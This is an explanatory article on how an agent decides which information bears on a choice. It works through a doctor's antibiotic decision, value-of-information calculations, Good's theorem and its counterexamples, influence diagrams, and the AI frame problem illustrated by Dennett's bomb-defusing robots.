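# Relevance in decision making: how an agent determines which information bears on a choice

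## What it means for information to bear on a choice

A piece of information is relevant to a choice when it ought to make a difference to what someone chooses. Nobody considers everything they know when making a decision, let alone everything they could find out. Every decision therefore depends on an earlier, usually unnoticed, selection of which facts, possibilities and consequences to consider. Decision theorists have studied what a good selection would be, while philosophers of mind and psychologists have studied how people make one. Researchers in artificial intelligence have had to build machines that make such selections.

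A small medical decision illustrates most of the problem. A man comes to his doctor with a sore throat, and she must decide whether to give him an antibiotic now or wait. She could take his temperature, look for pus on his tonsils, feel the glands in his neck, and send a swab to the laboratory. She could ask whether he has a cough, when the pain began, whether he is allergic to penicillin, whether he has an illness that weakens his immune system, and whether he has taken antibiotics recently. She could look up the price of the drug. She also remembers that a patient she saw last week with a sore throat ended up in hospital with an abscess, and she can see that this man is wearing a blue shirt.

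Not all of these twelve facts necessarily bear on the choice, and those that do bear on it in different ways. Antibiotics act on bacteria but not on viruses, so the first five facts matter because they change the probability that the cause is a streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause. Doctors add up such signs in simple scores such as the Centor score, which gives one point each for pus on the tonsils, tender glands, a history of fever and the absence of a cough. According to Patient.info's *Sore throat*, three or four points mean a 32–56% chance of streptococcus, and two or fewer mean 3–17%. The swab tests for streptococcus more directly.

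The allergy matters because it changes what happens if she prescribes penicillin, even though it has nothing to do with what is growing in his throat. The weakened immune system makes waiting more dangerous, and recent antibiotics may have left him with resistant bacteria. The price matters if it is high enough to be a burden on whoever pays it. Last week's patient and the shirt seem not to matter, but explaining why requires some terms.

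### Options, states and utilities

The doctor is an agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines as an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually a person. Animals and AI systems that choose based on information and goals also count. Her options are the things she can do. The states are the ways the world might be that she cannot control and is unsure about. An option together with a state gives an outcome, which is what she or her patient cares about. Her probabilities measure how confident she is in each state, and her utilities measure how good she considers each outcome. If we drastically simplify her problem to two options and two states, it fits in a small table of utilities.

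| | Streptococcus (probability 0.3) | Virus (probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic now | 100 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but they have a meaning. Zero and 100 are arbitrary ends of a scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. The 60 means that she is indifferent between giving a useless antibiotic to a man with a virus and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility with gambles like this.

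The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

This gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 for the antibiotic and 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70 for waiting. Under orthodox decision theory, she should prefer the option with the higher figure, so she should prescribe the antibiotic, though the difference is only 2 points.

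How close she is to changing her mind is easier to see from the threshold probability, the point at which the two options come out equal. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula:

$$P_t=\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

Here *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (100 − 0 = 100) and *H* is the harm of treating someone who does not (100 − 60 = 40). The threshold is about 0.286, just under her 0.3. A real doctor might well set a higher threshold. *Sore throat (acute)* (2018), a guideline from the English body NICE, reports that antibiotics shorten symptoms by about 16 hours on average and that withholding them rarely leads to complications. If she cut the benefit to 40 because of this evidence, the threshold would rise to 0.5 and she would wait.

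### Changing a probability and changing a choice

A fact can be relevant to a hypothesis or to a decision. It is evidentially relevant to a hypothesis if learning it changes the hypothesis's probability, given what the agent already knows, and relevant to a decision if learning it could change which option is best.

Suppose a finding lowers the probability of disease from 0.4 to 0.2. In the sore-throat case, this takes the probability below the doctor's threshold for treating, so she switches to waiting. If the disease is a clot in the lung, the threshold can be much lower. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for clinicians, reports that many physicians would start anticoagulant drugs at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. For them, the same drop from 0.4 to 0.2 would not change the decision to treat. The two findings are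 equally strong as evidence, but only the first bears on what to do. The primer therefore advises ordering a test only when its result could change how the patient is managed.

Whether the man has a fever is relevant to the doctor's decision because the answer could change it. If he has a fever, her probability rises from 0.3 and she prescribes, as she was already going to. If he has none, it may fall below 0.286, in which case she waits. The question is relevant even when the answer turns out to change nothing, so before she looks, she should assess it by all its possible answers.

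Facts can bear on a choice together even when none of them does alone. Suppose the doctor starts at a probability of 0.15, and pus and fever each double the odds of streptococcus (another invented figure). Either sign alone raises the probability to about 0.26, which is not enough to change her decision. If the signs are independent pieces of evidence, both together raise it to about 0.41, which is more than enough. Someone who checked the signs one at a time and discarded any that didn't change the decision would wrongly discard both.

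Under *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*, in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable, and if that fact "is of consequence in determining the action". The first condition is evidential relevance, and the second ties it to the decision. The evidence need not be able to change the verdict by itself. The committee that drafted the rule quoted a textbook's remark that "A brick is not a wall", and thought any stricter standard unworkable.

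### The same fact in a different decision

The same committee's notes describe relevancy as "not an inherent characteristic of any item of evidence" but a relation between the item and a matter to be proved. Whether a fact is relevant to a decision likewise depends on other things, including what the agent wants, what she can do and what she already knows. When any of these changes, so does the set of relevant facts.

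An agent's goals enter the decision through its utilities. If the doctor cares only about this patient, her choice doesn't depend on whether his pills contribute to antibiotic resistance in other people. If she cares about other patients as well, she might raise the harm she assigns to a needless prescription from 40 to 60. Her threshold then rises to 0.375, so at a probability of 0.3 she waits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. If the robot's job is to make tea, the relevant fact is that someone can now fill the cup, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, the shelf space where the cup stood matters instead.

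Which information bears on a choice depends just as much on the options. A patient's penicillin allergy strongly affects which drug a doctor should prescribe, but has little bearing on whether to treat now or wait if a safe and equally good substitute exists. The summary of NICE's *Sore throat (acute)* lists phenoxymethylpenicillin as the first choice, clarithromycin for people who cannot take it, and erythromycin for those who are allergic and pregnant. NICE also describes an option between treating and waiting, a back-up prescription that the patient uses if he is no better in three to five days. When this option is available, the doctor has reason to ask whether the patient lives near a pharmacy and has understood the instructions, which didn't matter when the only options were to treat now or wait.

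Whether information bears on a choice also depends on what the agent already knows. The primer *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease that is positive in 70% of people who have the disease and 15% of people who do not. If a patient's chest pain already makes the disease 90% likely, a positive result raises the probability to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 76%. Many physicians would treat him either way. If his history is less typical and the initial probability is about two-thirds, a positive result raises it to roughly 90% and a negative one lowers it to roughly 41% (calculated here with the primer's formula), so the decision to treat may well depend on the result.

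Even a patient's shirt can bear on a doctor's diagnosis. A rash like that of scarlet fever suggests a streptococcal infection, and a shirt buttoned to the neck can hide the rash. The shirt matters because it covers skin the doctor has not examined, though its colour is still irrelevant.

### What relevance is not

Truth is the easiest thing to distinguish from relevance. It may be true that a patient's shirt is blue, but that doesn't help a doctor choose a drug. False information can still bear on the choice. Somebody might have misread a childhood rash and recorded a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have, leading the doctor to switch drugs unnecessarily. She asked the right question and got a false answer, which is a different failure from never asking. *Relevance theory* (2004), an overview of an influential account of how people process information, makes truth part of relevance.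 On that account, an input is relevant to someone when it makes a worthwhile difference to their picture of the world, and false conclusions are not worth having. That is a reasonable use of the word, but for decisions it seems cleaner to keep truth and relevance separate, since an agent has to decide what to ask before it knows which answers are true.

Salient information is information that grabs attention. Last week's abscess is salient because it is vivid, frightening and recent, but it has almost no bearing on this man, whereas a dull line about immune-suppressing drugs on the third page of his notes could determine what to do for him. Clinicians often judge how probable something is by how easily they can recall similar events, a habit *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* calls "usually misleading".

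Similarity is a better guide than salience, but it can still mislead. A young man with fever, swollen glands and a recurring sore throat may closely resemble last month's patient with streptococcus, yet have glandular fever. The two patients match in most respects, but his infection is viral rather than bacterial, and that difference determines the treatment.

That leaves importance. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave the theory of choice under uncertainty its best-known form, has an example of a businessman thinking of buying some property. It appears in *The sure-thing principle* (republished online in 2012). The businessman considers the coming presidential election relevant to how attractive the purchase is. So he asks himself whether he would buy if the Republican were going to win, and finds that he would. He would also buy if the Democrat were going to win. The election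 may be the most important event of his year, and he can ignore it in deciding whether to buy. (He might not be able to ignore it in deciding how much to pay.)

Savage's theory includes a related axiom that an agent comparing two options may ignore any state in which both lead to the same outcome. If the man with the sore throat won't take his pills, prescribing and waiting lead to the same outcome for him, so the doctor can ignore that possibility when she ranks the two options.

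Not everyone's preferences obey the axiom, and the best-known exception is due to the economist Maurice Allais. A person chooses between two options before drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options. If those tickets are irrelevant, the two choices are equivalent, and these people's preferences are inconsistent.

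The usual defence is that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply ending up with nothing. If so, "nothing" on ticket 1 is a different outcome in the two choices, and the other tickets matter because they help make it different. So whether a fact is relevant depends on how finely one describes the outcomes, which the table of utilities does not determine.

### Leaving out and letting in

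An agent can misjudge relevance in two ways. In an omission error, the agent leaves out information that should have changed the decision. For example, a doctor doesn't ask about allergies, and her patient reacts to the penicillin. In an intrusion error, the agent lets information change the decision when it should not have. For example, the doctor prescribes penicillin for a man whose signs all point to a virus because she is still thinking about last week's abscess. A relevant fact can also intrude if the agent gives it so much weight that it determines a choice it should have influenced only slightly.

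An agent can reduce omissions by considering more information, but each extra item is another chance for something irrelevant to intrude. A filter reduces intrusions, but it can also exclude information that matters in a particular case. The scores NICE recommends are filters. FeverPAIN, the alternative to Centor, covers only fever, pus, a visit within three days, severely inflamed tonsils and the absence of cough or cold symptoms. It rightly leaves out last week's patient, but it also leaves out a weakened immune system, so NICE has to add separately that people at high risk of complications should be offered an antibiotic at once, whatever their score.

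American evidence law handles the two errors with two rules. Rule 401 sets a very low bar for relevance, which protects against omission. Rule 403, as Albano explains in *Relevant vs. Unfair Prejudice*, lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the danger of its misleading or prejudicing people substantially outweighs its value as proof. The court excludes such evidence because it does not trust the jury to weigh it properly.

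The trade-off between the two errors exists because an agent has limited time and imperfect judgement. Without those limits, it could consider the shirt and give it a weight of zero. Even a limited agent can reduce both errors at once with a better filter.

### The standard and the means of meeting it

People often confuse two questions about relevance. The first is which information *should* make a difference to a choice. Expected utility gives a fairly precise standard, at least once somebody has specified the options, states and utilities. The second is how an agent with limited time, memory and attention could come close to that standard. Applied literally, the standard does not help with the second question, because the direct way to find out whether a fact would change the decision is to work out the decision with the fact included, and by then the agent has already done the work it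 hoped to avoid.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that rational belief draws on all the evidence that is relevant and available, which makes it a mystery how people avoid being overwhelmed by irrelevant information. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply that nobody meets this requirement. In their example, you are planning dinner for Granny. You choose osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in it, and has complained that you always serve her kedgeree. You have far more evidence about her tastes, including her remark that good veal is now impossible to find, but you choose the dish without taking all of it into account.

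Sperber and Wilson therefore include the effort of understanding information in their definition of relevance. In another of their examples, you hold a lottery ticket. Someone could tell you that you have won $500, or could tell you that exactly one of these two statements is true: your ticket did not win the $500, and 49 is not the square root of 2207. Since 49 squared is 2401, the second statement is true, so you have won. The two messages are logically equivalent, so by the standard of decision theory they bear equally on what you should do next. Sperber and Wilson count the first as more relevant because it takes less work to understand.

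People surely use only part of the relevant evidence, but that does not explain how they arrive at a good part of it. Fodor responded to this kind of reply by arguing that pointing to human limits leaves open where to draw the boundary between evidence to consider and evidence to ignore. That question is the core of what philosophers call the frame problem. The doctor can use the boundary set by NICE, whose committee had trial evidence and time to debate it, but most decisions have no such committee behind them.

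## The value of information as a measure of relevance

Decision theory can sort facts into relevant and irrelevant, and it can also measure how much learning a fact would help. This measure, called the value of information, is in the same units as the utilities in the doctor's table. It builds on the simpler notion of evidential relevance, which probability theory defines exactly.

### Relevance as dependence

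A fact *A* is irrelevant to a hypothesis *C*, given background knowledge *B*, when adding *A* to the background leaves the probability of *C* where it was:

$$P(C\mid A,B)=P(C\mid B)$$

Statisticians call *A* and *C* conditionally independent given *B* if, once *B* is known, learning *C* doesn't change the probability of *A*. *C* is evidentially relevant to *A* when this condition fails, which is how *Some Remarks on the Logic of Probabilistic Relevance* (Fazio and Mascella, 2023) defines relevance. John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) contains an early version of this definition and a good example of why the background information *B* matters. If you draw balls from an urn by hand, a ball's colour doesn't affect its chance of being drawn. If you draw with a magnet, and you know that the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, the colour matters a great deal.

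New background knowledge can remove relevance or create it. Fever and pus are evidence for each other because a streptococcus can cause both. Once a doctor knows for certain whether her patient has a streptococcus, his fever may give her no further evidence of whether he has pus. In contrast, if two fair coins are tossed in separate rooms, you can't infer anything about one from the other until someone reports that they match. After that, you can work out how either coin landed by looking at the other.

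Keynes saw a problem with this definition. Suppose pus doubles the odds of streptococcus and a cough halves them (these figures are also invented). A man with both still has a 0.3 probability of streptococcus, so "he has pus and a cough" counts as irrelevant even though each symptom is relevant on its own. Keynes thought such evidence should count as relevant because it gives the doctor more information, even if it leaves the probability unchanged. He therefore preferred a stricter definition of irrelevance, under which a fact is irrelevant only if nothing that follows from it would change the probability.

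Keynes's stricter definition fails because it makes practically every fact relevant to every other, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed in an argument recounted by Gardenfors (1991) in *Belief Revision and Relevance*. For example, if the man's shirt is blue, it follows that *either* his shirt is blue *or* he has a streptococcus. Suppose a fifth of patients wear blue shirts, whatever is wrong with them. Learning only the either-or statement would raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.3 to about 0.68, because it rules out everyone who has a virus and a shirt of another colour. The stricter definition therefore counts the blue shirt as relevant to the man's throat.

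In *Propositional Relevance*, Bowles (1990) raises a different objection to the simple definition, that it makes relevance depend on when you learn something. If two facts each prove the same conclusion, the one you learn second is irrelevant under this definition, because the conclusion is already certain. This result is odd for Bowles's purpose, which is to determine whether an argument's premises support its conclusion, but it seems right for a doctor deciding whether to order a second swab after a conclusive first one.

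### What an answer is worth

Evidential relevance says nothing about what the agent stands to gain. For that we need the value of information, a concept that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace to a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. For a question *X* with possible answers *x*, it is

$$VoI(X)=\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a EU(a\mid x)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)$$

The first term describes an agent who asks before choosing. For each possible answer, she finds the option that would then be best, and she averages the results according to how likely each answer is. The second term is the best she can do without asking. The difference is what she can expect to gain from the answer, or equivalently what she can expect to lose by going without it. (Researchers call a loss of this kind regret.)

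Without further information, the doctor's best option is the antibiotic, worth 72. Suppose a perfect test would immediately show which infection the man has. She would prescribe the antibiotic if it was streptococcal and wait if it was viral, so her expected value before testing would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 100. The perfect test is therefore worth 100 − 72 = 28 points. A course page on the UBC Wiki describes this figure as the most you would pay a fortune teller.

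Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the swab is positive in 90% of people who have a streptococcus (its sensitivity) and negative in 80% of people who don't (its specificity). Among people like this man, 41% will test positive, and their probability of streptococcus rises to about 0.66, so she treats them. The other 59% test negative, their probability falls to about 0.05, and she waits. Taking the four combinations of result and disease in turn, her expected utility is

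$$0.27\times100+0.14\times60+0.03\times0+0.56\times100=91.4$$

The imperfect test is therefore worth 19.4 points per patient. Without it, she would have treated everybody. Testing lets her spare 56% of patients a useless antibiotic, gaining 40 points each time, but she also misses a streptococcus in 3% of patients, losing 100 points each time, so the average gain is 22.4 − 3 = 19.4. Although the test is valuable overall, the patients whose infection she misses are worse off than if nobody had tested them, because they would have been treated.

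Now suppose the man's symptoms are more typical and the doctor starts at a probability of 0.6. Treating him then has an expected utility of 84, and waiting has 40. She could check for a further sign, which is equally likely to be present or absent. Its presence would raise the probability to 0.7, and its absence would lower it to 0.5. Both are well above her threshold of 2/7, so she would treat him either way. Her expected utility would be 88 or 80, which averages to the 84 she already had, so checking for the sign is worth nothing to her even though the sign is evidence.

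The swab can also be worthless. With these utilities, it can change the doctor's decision only if her initial probability is between about 8% and 76%. Below that range she waits even after a positive result, and above it she treats even after a negative one. A perfect test has some value unless she is already certain, but its value is highest (about 28.6) when her probability is exactly at her threshold for treating, and only 5 when her probability is 5%. Information helps most when the agent is nearly indifferent between her options and a mistake would lose a lot of utility.

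The formula also accounts for Keynes's cancelling evidence. Asking about pus and cough may well be worthwhile because some combinations of answers would change the treatment, even if this man turns out to have both and the two findings cancel out.

### Facts that matter only together

Suppose you can bet on whether two fair coins have landed the same way up. You win $1 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong, so either bet is worth 50 cents. If you see only the first coin, the second is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Your bet is still worth 50 cents, so seeing that coin is worth nothing. The same is true of seeing only the second coin. Seeing both makes you certain to win $1, so seeing the pair is worth 50 cents.

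This case is worse than the earlier one, in which two signs could change the doctor's decision only together. Each sign changed the probability of streptococcus on its own, so a doctor who kept everything evidentially relevant would have kept both. A bettor who applied the same filter to one coin at a time would ignore both coins.

Gardenfors defines relevance in a way that covers such cases. Under this definition, a fact is irrelevant to a hypothesis only if learning it would also leave every other irrelevant fact irrelevant. Seeing the first coin makes the second one decisive, so the first coin is relevant. Gardenfors proves that the definition avoids Carnap's result, since it needn't make everything relevant, but it still counts a great deal as relevant. Suppose somebody tosses a coin in the doctor's waiting room, and the doctor might learn that it landed heads if and only if the man has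 a streptococcus. By itself, this statement leaves the probability of streptococcus at 0.3, but together with a look at the coin, it settles the diagnosis. The coin is therefore relevant to the man's throat. A sensible doctor would ignore the coin because nobody will ever tell her such a thing, but the definition doesn't supply that judgement about her situation.

Facts can also make each other redundant. A perfect swab is worth 28 points to the doctor, but a second one adds nothing once she has the first. So the value of a set of facts can be more or less than the sum of its members' values, and an agent can't find the best set just by ranking facts one at a time.

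### Why free information should help

In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities based on more data. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes her example. A card drawn from a full pack lies face down, so the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. You then notice a mark on its back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each figure is correct given the evidence behind it. Everyone would rather bet using the second, but it isn't obvious why it is better.

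The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in a three-page note in 1967. Good's theorem concerns an agent who can choose now or first make a free observation and then choose. It states that the expected utility of observing first is never lower. In the notation used above, with *e* for the possible results of the observation,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,EU(a\mid e)$$

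The left side is the value of looking and then choosing. The right side is the value of choosing now, since an option's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. The agent can pick a different option for each result on the left, but must pick one option for all of them on the right. She can still ignore what she sees and pick the option she would have chosen without looking, so looking cannot make her worse off on average.

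The two sides are equal only when one option is best whatever the result. Leaving ties aside, a free observation therefore has positive value exactly when it could change which option is best, which is what it means for a fact to be decision-relevant. The value of information also measures how relevant the fact is.

Good's argument had several forerunners. Hosiasson herself gave a closely related argument about repeated bets, and Savage included a proof in his 1954 book. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished two-page proof that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. The proof, published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, also shows how much the extra knowledge is worth.

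Strictly, the theorem concerns new observations, whereas the puzzle was partly about using evidence one already has. Torsell reports that Good replied by treating an agent's existing knowledge as a record, and looking something up in it as another observation. If looking things up takes practically no effort, the agent should continue until she has used the whole record. But people's records are far too large for this to be effortless.

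### When free information does harm

The theorem depends on its assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The most obvious assumption is that the observation is free. If the man has to wait two days for his swab result, and the delay makes the outcome 20 points worse whatever he has, testing first is worth 71.4 and prescribing at once is worth 72, so the doctor should skip the test. Working out what a result means also takes time and effort, and sometimes that alone outweighs the benefit of having the result.

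Knowing something can itself make you worse off. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an example in which you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography. You'd prefer the novel, for the suspense. If you first read a plot summary that reveals the villain, the novel would be spoiled and you'd pick the biography, so you are better off not reading the summary. A defender of the theorem can reply that the information isn't free because it takes away the suspense, and I. J. Good's proof does assume that learning the answer leaves the value of each option in each state unchanged. But then "free" has to mean much more than "requires no money or time".

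The theorem also assumes that the agent will respond correctly to what she learns. She must update by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that this evidence would turn up, and she must then choose the best option. The doctor in the earlier example starts at 0.6 and should move to 0.7 if she finds the sign and 0.5 if she doesn't. Suppose she overreacts when the sign is absent and takes the probability to be 0.2. She then waits, which is worth 50 at the true probability of 0.5, when the best option is worth 80. Since this happens half the time, her patients' average falls from 84 to 69 through an intrusion error, even though the evidence was free and genuine. If she knows this about herself, she has a good reason not to look, much as an American court has a reason to keep some relevant evidence from a jury.

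*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents who are left uncertain of what they observed, such as a doctor who glimpses the man's tonsils in bad light and is 80% sure that she saw pus.

The theorem breaks down for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, as Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?*. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed out of your sight, and you are offered a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. You would accept, since the bet is worth $1 on average. Suppose also that you know so little about some claim that you can only put its probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Before you bet, someone offers to tell you whether the coin and the claim match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. Whichever answer you get, your probability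 of heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. If you are cautious and judge bets by their worst case, you will then refuse the bet. You can foresee this, so you would pay not to be told. Bradley and Steele acknowledge that their result depends on how such an agent should plan a sequence of choices, which is controversial.

Finally, other people may react to what the agent knows. Suppose a man can take a free genetic test before buying health insurance. Without the test, the insurer charges him $1,000. If he takes it, the insurer can see the result and will charge $200 or $1,800, with equal probability. He would pay the same on average, but he would face a gamble instead of a fixed price, which most people buying insurance don't want. If he could take the test secretly, it would not harm him in this way.

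Schwarz describes a case in which reading a note lowers your expected payoff. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. A friend who watched passes you a note about which box holds the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you will take the box the psychologist expected and get $1. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The argument assumes causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would bring about.

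Schwarz concludes that Good's theorem is false as people usually state it. That seems fair for the slogan that free information never hurts. But when a doctor looks down a patient's throat, she changes neither the infection nor the value of the drugs, and the infection wasn't determined by a prediction of what she would do. She should look if it takes a few seconds and she can be trusted to use the evidence well.

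### Reading relevance off a diagram

The doctor needs many probabilities to compute the value of a question, but an influence diagram can sometimes show, without any numbers, that a question has no value. An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows connect uncertain variables, the decision, and the utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when she chooses.

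Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

```
race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade
high school → predicted grade
gender → predicted grade
```

In this imaginary group of students, race influences which high school someone attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and gender has no effect on grades. The model receives each applicant's school and gender.

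To test whether a variable could have value, we draw an arrow from it to the decision, if there isn't one already. We then treat the decision and everything else the agent observes as known, and trace every path from the variable to the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it, just as knowing whether the man has a streptococcus cut the link between his fever and his pus. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, which blocks the path *unless* the agent knows it or something it influences, just as the two coins were unconnected until someone reported that they matched. If every path is blocked, a condition called d-separation, the variable has no value.

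The high school passes the test because its path to accuracy, through education and grade, is open. Gender fails because known variables block both of its paths to accuracy. The first path goes through only the predicted grade, which counts as known. The second goes through the predicted grade and then the high school, which is also known and blocks the path.

The model doesn't receive the applicant's race, and adding it would have no value, because every route from race to the real grade passes through the school, which the model already receives. If the university removed the school from the inputs, race could become valuable. Keynes illustrated the same dependence on background knowledge with a magnet. Race can affect the predictions even when it has no value as an extra input, because it influences the school, and an accurate model uses the school.

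Earlier researchers had shown that a variable that fails this test never has value. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse for problems with a single decision, showing that if a variable passes, it has value under some choice of probabilities and utilities. So no test that uses the diagram alone can correctly rule out more variables.

Passing the test shows only that a fact could have value. In a diagram of the coin bet, each coin passes on its own, because it influences whether the coins match and therefore whether you win. With fair coins, seeing just one still has zero value. But if the second coin lands heads 70% of the time, seeing the first raises your chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The value was zero only because the probabilities balanced exactly, and the diagram doesn't show probabilities. The test would therefore never discard the coins, but it also keeps facts that turn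 out to be worthless, and it can't rank the ones it keeps.

People originally drew influence diagrams to improve their own decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses the same kind of test to predict which information an AI system would benefit from observing, given its objective. Both uses require knowing which arrows to draw. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system's designers can often determine some of the arrows from its design. A doctor diagramming her own decision has to rely on medical research and experience.

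### Facts that are not in the model

All these methods start from a finished model. Suppose the man's throat hurts because a fish bone is stuck in it. The doctor's table has one column for streptococcus and one for viruses, but none for a fish bone. If she uses it to calculate the value of asking "Did you eat fish yesterday?", she will correctly get zero, because neither answer would change the probability of either column or any of the four utilities.

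She could add the column, but only after thinking of fish bones, which was the hard part. She can value any question only once it is on her list. Even a short list gives her a lot to work out, because of joint relevance. The twelve facts she might consider about a sore throat form 4,095 sets, and she can't work out the value of a set from the values of its members.

Keynes thought that we have to judge which evidence is relevant before we can apply the rules of probability, and that these judgements are "not easily reduced to rule". The value of information supplies a rule, but only for facts already in the model. How to build the model, and what to leave out of it, is a separate problem.

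## The frame problem: why an agent cannot check everything

The doctor's table had no column for a fish bone because she hadn't thought of one. Giving an agent a very large stock of facts might prevent such omissions, but the agent would then have to work out which facts matter. Researchers in artificial intelligence discovered how hard this is in the 1960s, when they tried to build machines that would plan by logical deduction. Before such a machine could work out the result of moving a box, it needed a long list of things that moving the box would *not* change. This was the original frame problem, and logicians have largely solved it. Philosophers gave the same name to the wider problem of how any agent limits its reasoning to what is relevant, and they still disagree about it.

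### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in 1969. They were trying to set out in logic what a machine would need to know about making a phone call. To prove that looking up a number and dialling it would lead to a conversation, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because their other premises didn't rule out losing it.

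The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which a machine has only two rules about the effects of actions. Painting an object a certain colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it in that place.

Suppose an object is red and in the house. The machine paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone can see that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the machine can deduce only that it is in the garden. This is because neither the rule for painting nor the rule for moving specifies that an object keeps its colour when it is moved.

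The obvious repair is to add two more rules, called frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. Two extra rules are manageable, but *M* actions and *N* properties make *MN* pairs, and almost every pair needs its own axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. If a household robot has 100 actions and tracks 1,000 properties, and each action changes five of them, it needs 100 × 995 = 99,500 axioms just to state what each action leaves unchanged. A general rule can't replace these axioms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* that "if anything is blue, it stays blue" is false, since somebody may paint it red.

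People seem to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Ordinary logic can't express this assumption because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the machine can conclude that a blue object is still blue after being moved, it must still conclude this when told that the object was moved into a pot of red paint. Its designers could add an exception for pots of paint, but the list of possible exceptions is endless.

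Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. One early method was to assume as few changes as the known facts allow. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this goes wrong, with an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits a moment, and fires it at a turkey. We expect two changes, in which the gun becomes loaded and the turkey dies. But the gun could instead become loaded and then unload itself during the wait, so that the turkey survives. That story also has only two changes, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

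Later solutions specify what can cause each property to change. In Raymond Reiter's version, an object is blue after an action exactly when the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. Each property needs one such axiom, which covers every action the robot can perform, so 1,000 properties need about 1,000 axioms. Waiting does not unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, which is the correct result. Researchers also had to handle simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain or indirect effects, and continuous change. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as now "more-or-less solved".

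Reiter's axioms are compact because they rely on someone having already listed everything that can change each property. If the list for colour leaves out paint, the machine will be wrong about the colour of an object that has been painted.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduces the wider problem with a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. This is an omission error, because R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but never worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

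Its designers build R1D1, a robot that deduces the side effects of an action before acting. Each deduction is correct, but there is no end to them. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes just as it begins to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb goes off again. R2D1 can tell which implications are relevant, but only by examining every one, which takes as long as R1D1's deductions.

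Some early real-world planning programs made a mistake close to R1's by assuming that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett observes that if he tells such a program he is carrying a plate to the table, it will leave the turkey from his sandwich in the kitchen. R2D1's mistake is just as tempting. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who noted that a deductive system given statements about relevance still draws every unwanted conclusion, and then draws more about how irrelevant those conclusions are.

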